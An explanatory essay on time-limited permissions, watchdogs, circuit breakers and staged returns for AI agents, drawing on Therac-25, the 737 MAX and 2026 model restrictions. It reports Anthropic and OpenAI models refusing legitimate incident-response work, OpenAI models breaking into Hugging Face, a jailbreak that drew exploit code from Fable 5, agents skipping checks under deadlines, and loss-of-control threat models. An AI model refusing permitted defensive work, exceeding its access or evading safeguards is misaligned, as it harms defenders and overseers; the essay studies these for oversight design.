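*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed time-limited permissions for file caching. Workstations on a network kept local copies of files because reading a copy was faster than contacting the server, but a copy became outdated as soon as somebody changed the original. Under a lease of, say, ten seconds, a workstation may use its copy without contacting the server, and the server delays any change to the file until the workstation approves it or the lease ends. If the workstation crashes or the network fails, the change is delayed a few seconds until the lease ends, but nobody works with outdated data.

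A permission granted as a lease expires unless somebody renews it, so an agent's permission will end even if an engineer has lost her connection to the agent. If the permission were indefinite, she would have to send a message to withdraw it, and the message might not arrive. One version of the Andrew file system relied on messages like this, and when one failed to arrive, a workstation could go on using out-of-date files for up to ten minutes.

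Suppose that the enforcement point runs next to the agent and gets its leases from a control server elsewhere. In the worst case, the connection fails just after a renewal. If the agent takes *r* actions a minute, the lease lasts *T* minutes and clock error adds at most *ε* minutes, the number of actions the agent can take after contact is lost is at most

*n* = *r*(*T* + *ε*).

At 60 actions a minute, a five-minute lease allows about 300 actions, and a clock error of ten seconds adds another ten.

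The bound fails if the agent can speed up, so the enforcement point also has to cap the agent's rate. If the agent can start ten helpers, each with its own lease, the limit becomes 3,000. As Gray and Cheriton point out, a leaseholder with a slow clock keeps using a lease after the server considers it expired, and if the clock stops, there is no bound. The agent must therefore not be able to set the clock. In their design, the leaseholder also subtracts the message's travel time and an allowance for clock error from the lease term, so it normally stops slightly early.

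The bound also limits the number of actions but not the harm each one can do, and PocketOS lost its database to a single call. Gray and Cheriton suggest a lease of zero for files that many people change, so that every use requires a new check. Irreversible actions should also require a new check each time, with leases reserved for reading and for edits that staff can undo.

A shorter lease allows fewer actions before it expires but causes more false stops when the network fails briefly. Suppose the connection fails 20 times a day, and the durations of the failures are exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 seconds. If the enforcement point renews its lease about every second, a failure stops the agent only if it outlasts the lease. For a lease of *T* seconds, the probability is e^(−*T*/30).

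| Lease | Actions after contact is lost | False stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 10 | 14 a day |
| 30 seconds | 30 | 7 a day |
| 1 minute | 60 | 3 a day |
| 2 minutes | 120 | One every 3 days |
| 5 minutes | 300 | One every 3 years |

Shortening the lease from five minutes to two is probably worthwhile, since it prevents up to 180 actions and causes a false stop about every three days. Shortening it from one minute to ten seconds prevents only 50 more actions and causes about 12 extra false stops a day. Real networks occasionally fail for hours, so even a five-minute lease will cause more false stops than the table shows.

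Renewals also take time and network capacity, but even a short lease avoids most of this overhead. A workstation that reads *R* files a second under a lease of *T* seconds needs one renewal for every 1 + *RT* reads. In the system that Gray and Cheriton measured, *R* was about 0.86, so a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to about 10% of what a check at every read would need, and longer leases saved little more.

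A lease can also run out in the middle of a task. The enforcement point should check that the lease will outlast an indivisible step before letting the step begin. If switching the last two web servers takes 40 seconds and the lease has 30 seconds left, the agent has to renew the lease first.

### Watchdog timers

Unlike a lease, which ends a permission, a watchdog timer restarts the computer itself. It is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that triggers the restart unless the computer's software regularly resets it. If a program normally resets the counter every tenth of a second and the limit is one second, a freeze interrupts the program for about a second plus the time to restart. Engineers use watchdogs in devices that are hard to reach, such as spacecraft.

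A timely reset shows only that the code that sends it is still running. Some watchdogs therefore also reject resets that come too early, which catches a program stuck in a fast loop. The example agent would pass both checks while editing the wrong customer's records. A watchdog is more useful when it checks the agent's monitor and log. If either stops sending its regular signal, the enforcement point restricts the agent, so an attacker gains nothing by disabling the monitor.

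An ordinary watchdog restarts the computer and then lets it resume normal work. This is reasonable when the fault is rare and temporary, but a lasting fault will return. In July 1997, the computer of NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander restarted itself several times because a minor task was holding up an important one, which then missed its deadline. The restarts kept the lander working, but each ended that day's remaining activities. Engineers reproduced the fault on a replica on Earth with detailed logging on, then sent the lander a small software change.

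A watchdog should save a copy of the AI agent's memory as evidence and then restart the agent in the restricted state, because an agent that restarts with all its permissions may repeat the harm.

### Circuit breakers in software

When one program keeps calling a service that has failed, the calls tie up both. A circuit breaker is a component between them that blocks the calls for a while. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* with making the idea popular. The names of the states come from electrical circuits, so "closed" means that requests get through. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes the cycle:

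1. In the closed state, the breaker passes on requests and counts recent failures.
2. If there are too many failures within a set period, the breaker opens. It refuses every request immediately and starts a timer.
3. When the timer ends, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, it closes. If any of them fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

The wait can be very short. The default in one of its libraries is five seconds, according to Microsoft (2025).

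A trial request is a good way to check whether an overloaded service has recovered. If the service is still overloaded, the request will probably fail, which does little harm because the user just gets another error message.

A circuit breaker blocks requests to a failing service for a set time, then lets a few through as a trial and restores normal operation if they succeed. This doesn't suit an agent under suspicion, because the trial action might be the one that does the damage. A trial can also miss harmful behavior. An agent that does something harmful once in every 1,000 actions will pass a trial of ten actions 99% of the time, and one that follows an attacker's instructions may behave perfectly until it can send email again. Waiting also doesn't repair the agent. Even for ordinary services, Microsoft notes that recovery depends on something outside the breaker, such as restarting a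 failed component.

Fowler also describes a simpler breaker that stays open until somebody resets it. This is the better model for an agent. The company can still run trials, but with simulated tools or on actions that staff can easily undo. A person should decide what the results mean.

Circuit breakers can also spread a small failure. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, describes a database split by customers' names across three machines. If a convention of people called Aaron overloads the machine for A to H, a breaker for the whole database also cuts off Jane and Tracy, whose machines still work. If the breaker doesn't open, it doesn't help Aaron. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that the program making the calls usually doesn't have enough information about the database to tell which calls would go to the overloaded machine.

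For AI agents, the right scope of restrictions depends on whether the cause is local. A poisoned email in one agent's inbox justifies restricting that agent and any others that received the email. A fault in the model affects every copy of it, as the flaw in Cruise's software did. The company will often not know at first whether the cause is local. Until it does, it could severely restrict the agent that misbehaved and hold only irreversible actions by the others.

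### Trading halts in the United States and China

Stock exchanges also use the name "circuit breaker" for a rule that halts the whole market after a large fall. In the US, the rule compares the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, with the previous day's close. Falls of 7% and 13% each halt trading for 15 minutes if they occur before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

The 7% limit halted the market four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The exchanges prepared the report with advisers from six financial firms.

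| Date | Halt began | Fall by the end of the day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time, and after each halt every company in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the scheduled restart. The main futures exchange, where traders bet on the index itself, was slower because its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. In the meantime, traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts. The options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 late trades, which was possible only because a trade is easy to reverse soon after it happens. Since October 2020, trading has resumed in two stages, with futures starting five minutes before shares so that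 share traders can see some prices first.

China introduced a similar rule on 1 January 2016. A move of 5% in either direction halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% halted it for the rest of the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the market had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and within seven minutes the fall reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January, the fall reached 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading had resumed. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day, after four trading days. Its spokesman said the rule was not the main cause of the slump, but its "negative effect" had outweighed the positive one (Fortune, 2016). Analysts thought the limits were too low and too close together.

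Critics of trading halts argue that an approaching halt speeds up selling because investors rush to sell while they still can, which economists call the magnet effect. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, looked for this effect in second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the market approached a limit, ordinary volatility and the chance that the next price would be lower stayed about the same, but sudden price jumps became more likely. They found no such link in a comparison period without the halt rule, even though the market fell far enough to have triggered a halt. Demand to trade immediately rose near the limit, but the supply of offers did not, which may explain the jumps.

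This is fairly good evidence that the effect existed in China, but it comes from only two days with halts. Earlier studies of other markets had conflicting results, and most cover price limits on single shares.

The American evidence mostly suggests the opposite. Research by WFE, the global industry group for exchanges, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts of March 2020. The MWCB Working Group found that prices became steadier after trading resumed. Both groups represent exchanges that wrote or apply such rules. Prices also tend to settle after a shock without any halt, so the halts may not have caused the steadier prices. But the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the limit. The halt of 16 March came one second after the opening, before most of the index's shares had started trading, so that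 day provides very little evidence of how traders behave as a limit approaches.

The magnet effect therefore seems real in some markets, and is probably strongest when a small further fall would trigger a long closure. In China, the limits were two percentage points apart, compared with six or seven in the US. A deadline could have a similar effect on the example agent, which might skip its checks to finish a task before its write access ends. The company can reduce this risk by making lease extensions easy to request and refusing any new step that the agent can't complete in time.

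Trading halts end after a set time because the exchange itself isn't faulty. The pause gives investors time to think, and nobody has to find and repair a cause before trading resumes.

### Therac-25

Treatment with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, was also easy to resume after a stop, but in this case the machine itself was faulty. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only eleven of the machines.

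When the machine detected an error, it could stop in two ways. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. After a "treatment pause", the operator could continue by pressing a single key, "P", and could do this up to five times before the machine forced a reset. Pauses were common. At one clinic, the machine reported as many as 40 dose-rate errors on some days, and an operator involved in one accident testified that she had stopped paying attention to such messages. She had also been told in training that the machine had so many safeguards that an overdose was virtually impossible.

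On 26 July 1985, a radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, paused five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the same thing happened. After five pauses, the machine suspended treatment, and a technician found nothing wrong with it. AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that the patient had absorbed between 13,000 and 17,000 rads of radiation, compared with about 200 in a normal single treatment.

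AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that reported the machine's turntable position. It modified the design and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Canada's radiation regulator wanted dose-rate errors to suspend treatment, so that the operator could no longer continue by pressing one key. AECL instead cut the permitted retries from five to three.

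In Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, quickly corrected it to "e" for electron beam, and started the treatment. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered only 6 of 202 units. The operator couldn't see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second dose hit him. He died five months later from complications of the overdose.

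The clinic took the machine out of service the next day. AECL's engineers tested it for a day without reproducing the error and suggested an electrical fault, which an independent firm then ruled out. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April. On 11 April, it gave another patient an overdose, and he died three weeks later. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator then worked out the cause by repeating what she had done. If she corrected the entry fast enough, the software missed part of the change. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager told him to type faster.

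The clinic had good reasons to think the machine was safe, but all of them came from failing to find a fault, which is weak evidence if nobody has recreated the conditions of the accident. The one-key restart didn't cause the first dose, but it triggered a second one in Tyler. AECL had made it easy to resume because pauses usually meant something minor. The effort needed to resume should depend on the worst problem the alarm could plausibly indicate.

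An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error. When students at the University of Chicago made unusual corrections, the machine blew fuses because separate protective circuits prevented the beam from turning on, and nobody was hurt. Those circuits enforced safety independently of the software, and AECL had left them out of the newer Therac-25.

The US Food and Drug Administration declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986 and asked its manufacturer, AECL, for a plan to correct it. Clinics kept using the machines while the FDA and AECL negotiated, and in January 1987 a different software error caused another patient to receive an overdose in Yakima, Washington. The American and Canadian regulators asked clinics to stop routine treatment only after that overdose, and the pause lasted until August. AECL eventually added hardware safeguards, which work regardless of which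 software error occurs.

### A staged return

Before the example agent gets its abilities back, the company should complete these steps in order:

1. It finds the cause. An explanation is good enough when staff can use it to make the fault happen again.
2. It tests the fix against the recorded incident, with simulated tools.
3. It checks the logs for other damage, for missing entries, and for other agents that received the same input.
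4. Somebody outside the agent's department reviews this evidence and approves the return.
5. It restores abilities one at a time, starting with those that are easiest to undo.

The second step needs more than one replay, because a model may respond differently each time. If the agent misbehaved in 30% of replays before the fix, a fix that did nothing would still produce ten clean replays in a row about 3% of the time. If it misbehaved in 1% of replays, the company would need about 300 clean ones for similar confidence. Staff should measure how often the old version fails before they test the new one. OpenAI replayed earlier misbehaviour before it restored access to its long-horizon model, but it didn't publish failure rates.

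When nobody finds the cause, the company can still bring the agent back if it adds an independent safeguard that would prevent the same harm whatever the cause. After the Hamilton accident, a consultant recommended a separate sensor for the turntable's position, and the clinic's lawyer and the Canadian regulator also requested one. AECL didn't install one at the time.

For the example agent, the fifth step might look like this. The amounts of checking are only illustrative.

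| Stage | Ability restored | Check before the next stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Editing a copy of the database | Staff find no unexplained edits in a day's work |
| 2 | Editing live records, with old values kept | Staff check 300 edits and find no errors |
| 3 | Deploying code to one of the five web servers | An engineer reviews every deployment for a week |
| 4 | Deleting records, with a 48-hour delay | Nobody has had to cancel a deletion for two weeks |
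| 5 | Sending routine email without approval | Staff continue to read a random sample |

If 300 randomly chosen edits contain no errors, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Checking them takes ten hours at two minutes per edit. But at 60 edits a minute, an error rate just under 1% would still produce almost 36 wrong edits an hour, so a clean sample isn't enough to justify removing every safeguard. The delay on deletions should probably be permanent, and payments and unusual emails should still need approval.

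If the agent fails a check, it should go back to the full restriction rather than the previous stage, because the failure suggests that the company misdiagnosed the cause. The company can also restore each ability for only a day or a week at a time, so that it lapses if staff are too busy to do the check.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the Therac-25 cases, the clinic and the manufacturer decided when to resume using the machine, and both had reasons to do so quickly. Aviation regulators decided when the Boeing 737 MAX could fly again.

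Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one operated by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add pilot instructions to the flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed on 13 March 2019.

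The grounding had no end date, so the MAX would stay grounded until the FAA decided otherwise. Boeing repeatedly predicted an earlier return than the FAA would accept. In December 2019, FAA administrator Steve Dickson told Boeing's chief executive that the company's schedule was unrealistic and could give the impression that Boeing was trying to pressure the FAA to act faster. Boeing dismissed its chief executive later that month and halted MAX production for several months.

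The delay gave the FAA time to find more faults. In June 2019, its pilots found in a simulator that a failure in a flight computer could also push the nose down, and that they might take too long to recover. Boeing then had to redesign the software so that the aircraft's two flight computers check each other. In the final version, MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once each time the nose is too high, and can't push the nose down with more force than the pilots can overcome by pulling back.

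The FAA lifted the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Before each aircraft could return to service, the airline had to install the new software, separate certain wires, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. For newly built aircraft, the FAA issued the safety certificates itself instead of delegating this to Boeing. On 29 December, American Airlines became the first US airline to carry passengers on the MAX again.

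Leaving the decision to a regulator didn't guarantee independence, since the FAA had delegated much of the 737 MAX's original approval to Boeing staff and had let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash. Other regulators partly made up for this. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency did its own review and waited until January 2021, and China's regulator didn't approve the changes until December 2021. The long grounding was extremely expensive for Boeing and its airlines, but passengers could take other aircraft, so a mistaken delay did much less harm than a mistaken restart could have.

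The developers of AI agents in the US still make this decision themselves, as OpenAI did when it restarted evaluations on 7 July 2026.

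## Restricting an AI model that is already in public use

The company in the example can restrict its own agent, but only the provider can restrict the model behind it, because the model runs on the provider's computers. Restricting the model affects thousands of customers at once, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The provider often doesn't know what those customers use the model for, so it can't easily tell whom a restriction would harm.

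### What a provider can restrict

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts a provider's options into five groups, drawing heavily on an earlier paper about evaluating models for extreme risks. The speeds, precision and costs in this table are rough estimates for a model that customers use over the internet.

| Restriction | Speed | Precision | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
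| Users: block certain accounts, or admit only approved ones | Minutes, if the provider already knows who they are | High for a known account, low if its owner can open another | Low for a few blocks, high if only approved users keep access |
| Request rates: cap prompts per hour | Minutes | Low, since the cap slows everyone | Moderate, and highest for busy customers |
| Features: filter outputs, stop customers from retraining the model, shorten its working memory | Minutes to switch off a feature, days or weeks to train a new filter | Fairly high for a good filter | Some harmless requests fail |
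| Uses: ban high-stakes applications, or withhold tools such as web browsing | Minutes to withhold a tool, weeks to enforce a written ban | Low, unless the provider can tell what customers are doing | High for customers in the banned field |
| Full withdrawal | Minutes to hours | None | Every customer loses the model |

A cap on requests is a good way to limit harm that depends on volume. A limit of 100 prompts an hour barely affects a person who types 20, but an agent that makes 60 calls a minute reaches it in less than two minutes. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which a provider raises its cap, customers build agents that were impractical under the old one, and somebody uses such agents to destabilise a small country. The provider then restores the old cap for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. But an attacker with 50 accounts can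 send 50 times as many requests, so a cap works much better if the provider also checks who opens accounts.

A provider has to make its list of approved customers before an incident, because nobody can check thousands of customers in an afternoon. The list can also fail, as in a second scenario where the provider considers keeping approved customers connected but withdraws the model completely because it decides that attackers could break into their accounts.

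O'Brien and colleagues caution that one common method of retraining a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous ability in place, even though retraining looks more precise than a filter. The method only steers the model away from dangerous outputs, so an unusual prompt may still bring the ability out.

Fully withdrawing a model becomes more expensive the longer it has been available. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses could depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model that many products rely on, especially if a less careful competitor would gain their customers. They suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be needed to overcome this reluctance.

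### Two restrictions by OpenAI

| Model | Restriction | Who decided | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Return to the previous version | OpenAI | Begun on 28 April 2025 and finished about a day later |
| Claude Fable 5 | Full withdrawal | The US government | 12 to 30 June 2026, with access back on 1 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | No advanced cyber work for ordinary users | OpenAI | From the launch on 3 September 2026, with no end date |

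On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that some testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it went ahead because the standard tests and a trial with users looked good. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. This was quick but only reduced the problem. On Monday, OpenAI began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults.

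This was a good order because the weak measure limited the harm while the slower one took effect. The rollback was also unusually easy, since the previous version was ready to use and users had been content with it a few days earlier.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities before customers could come to depend on them. On 1 September 2026 it classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities, and OpenAI plans to widen access through its Daybreak programme.

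### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

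Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A provider can target a restriction only as precisely as it can identify its users. The few organisations using Mythos 5 were easier to identify, and on 26 June the government let some American ones use it again, four days before it lifted the order for everyone else.

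The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

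If that is right, the suspension prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. Under the decision rule *p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*), a restriction that prevents so little is justified only if misuse is almost certain. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and on 12 June the government could not know whether the same trick would unlock more dangerous abilities in a model that had been public for three days. A suspension of a few days to find out seems defensible, but it is harder to see why it took 18 days.

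Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller model that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to important new models, telling it quickly about serious ways around the safeguards, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and working towards a common industry standard. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although no federal law requires such approval.

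The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests in routine coding. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the user usually gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so the block may do little to stop this technique unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards refuse the request.

Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score each jailbreak (a method of bypassing a model's safeguards) on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, but the scores would be more credible if someone other than the developer assigned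 them.

### When restrictions stop the defenders

Defenders of computer systems use the same capabilities as attackers, so restricting an AI model can hinder them too. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the Fable 5 suspension, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). A month later, a provider's own safeguards caused the same problem for a company under attack.

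OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 9 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to help analyse a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff first tried leading commercial models, but the analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they ran on their own computers. It helped them finish in hours a job that would usually take days.

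Hugging Face did not name the commercial models at first, but in a later report it identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said that they "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Fable had returned with its stricter classifier only about two weeks earlier, which may have contributed to the refusals, but Opus refused too.

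An attack command looks the same whether an attacker wants to improve it or a defender wants to understand it, and an attacker can easily claim to be a defender. A classifier can't distinguish the two using only the conversation, so the provider needs outside evidence of who is asking.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that in an active incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, went further, arguing that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do without difficulty. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model to battle*, reports both comments and notes that Delangue's business is built on open models. Sacks's argument holds for abilities that are freely available elsewhere, but not for those that only the strongest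 models have. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

OpenAI (2026) responded by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted defenders less restricted models. This helped one well-known victim after the incident. In August, Anthropic announced plans to expand its own scheme, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the scheme had three levels of access by 6 October instead of one. The lowest covers incident response and malware analysis, and is open to individuals as well as organisations. Anthropic's page does not mention Hugging Face, so the incident may not have caused the change.

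Applicants for the lowest level have to prove their identity, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Companies should apply before an attack begins, because a two-day wait would have taken up half of the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about four days. Even approved users may meet some refusals, and most have to let Anthropic retain their data. An incident log can contain working passwords, so some companies will prefer to run a model on their own machines. Hugging Face advises every defender to choose and test one before an incident.

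Providers now also decide which defenders deserve help. By June 2026, before the Fable 5 launch, companies had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an earlier Mythos model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A small hospital may need the help more than a large bank does, but it has less influence.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

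Hugging Face could rely on GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had no way to stop it from using the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable computers can copy them and run the model without contacting the developer again. The developer can take down the original download, but existing copies keep working.

None of the five groups of restrictions works once people can run the model on their own computers. The developer can't block a user it can't identify or slow down requests it never receives. Users can remove any filter supplied with the model and retrain the model to stop refusing. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their proposals because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for them. They are also largely unenforceable when somebody steals or leaks a model's weights.

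Websites can still stop hosting the model's files, and cloud companies can refuse to run it for customers. These partial measures make the model less convenient to obtain, which probably deters casual users, but a determined attacker needs only one copy.

The developer of an open model therefore has to make the safety decision before release. Suppose that a newly discovered ability in a model causes $1 million of harm a day. If the provider of a closed model withdraws it after three days, the harm totals $3 million. If an open model stays in use for a year before defenders have fixed the weaknesses it exploits, the harm totals $365 million, about 120 times as much. For the expected harm to be the same, the probability that the open model has such an ability would have to be about 120 times lower. This calculation leaves out the benefits of open models, including those to defenders such as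 Hugging Face, and a developer should weigh these benefits against the harm.

### What customers need

If the example company's agent had used Fable 5, its requests would have started to fail without warning on the evening of Friday 12 June. Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to many models, told those customers that it did not know "if or when" Fable 5 would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*.

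The company needs a fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or a person. A second model from the same provider would have been enough in June, because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models, but a model from another provider also protects against a wider outage or a dispute with the first provider. Staff should test the fallback on the company's own tasks beforehand. If the main model gets 98% of 1,000 daily tasks right and the fallback gets 90%, errors rise from 20 a day to 100. After a switch, the agent should therefore start in the restricted state, with its irreversible actions on hold, until staff have seen how the new model behaves.

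When a provider retires a model on a schedule, advance notice lets customers test the replacement first. In an emergency, customers may get no notice. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that providers and customers agree in advance on fallbacks for uses where an interruption could hurt somebody, and that they write the provider's right to impose restrictions into the contract. A hospital could then insist on a phone call to its duty manager and a place on the approved list.

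Version pinning means requesting a specific version of a model by its full name instead of the newest one. It protects customers from unexpected updates like the one to GPT-4o. It doesn't help when the provider withdraws the pinned version, and it can leave customers with a fault that the provider has already fixed elsewhere. Pinning also doesn't freeze the safeguards around the model. Fable 5 had the same name in July as in June but refused more requests. Customers should therefore rerun their tests regularly, even if the version number hasn't changed.

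### Who could order a restriction

The government based the Fable 5 order on export controls but in practice used them as an emergency power. Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known US use of those controls for this kind of purpose. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic objected to how the government acted but not to the idea of such a power. It wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. A law could at least require the government to give reasons and set a review date, neither of which Anthropic says it received in June.

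| Place | Who can order a restriction | What is in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | The European Commission | Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses |
| United States | The Commerce Department, through export controls | Used once, in June 2026, without a law written for AI |
| California and New York | Neither state's law centres on this | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents |
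| China | Regulators of generative AI services | They can suspend a service for serious violations, and a national committee has issued emergency guidelines |

The Chinese guidelines, issued in September 2025, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover incident response from preparation to recovery. China's national emergency plan also lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the country's measures mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. It recommends requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to what they will do if a model crosses a danger threshold.

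Researchers have proposed much stronger powers to deal with a model that has escaped its operators' control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, from systems that work against their operators. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly. For hostile systems, it recommends measures that officials escalate deliberately, from isolating a few machines to shutting down networks, data centres and finally power supplies. The more drastic steps would need national-security authorisation. The proposal has not become law anywhere, and several similar plans from research institutes also remain proposals.

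The paper does not cover how to detect or verify such an incident, and maintains that the response should work even if both are done poorly. This seems doubtful for the drastic steps. If a mistaken shutdown of a country's data centres cost $20 billion and a justified one prevented a loss of $100 billion, officials should order a shutdown only if the probability of a real incident were above 17%. Poor detection would rarely justify that much confidence. The paper's case for resilience is stronger. If hospitals, food suppliers and payment systems could manage without the data centres for a few days, a mistaken shutdown might cost only $5 billion, and the threshold would fall to about 5%.

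Inspectors also have to check that the provider has complied with an order. Anyone can confirm that a public model has been withdrawn by sending it a request, though inspectors would have to try every cloud company that offers it. A partial restriction is harder to check. If a provider claims to block a technique at least 99% of the time, an inspector can test the claim with 300 varied requests, much as the example company checks 300 edits during a staged return. The result would apply only to requests like those tested. CAISI's tests of Fable 5 show that a government can do this kind of testing when the provider cooperates.

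It is much harder to check what a developer does with a model internally. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. The public had never had access to the prototype, so no outsider could test the claim by sending it a request. To check the claim, an inspector would need OpenAI's logs, the cooperation of its staff, or records from the data centres that ran the model.

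## The 2026 agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

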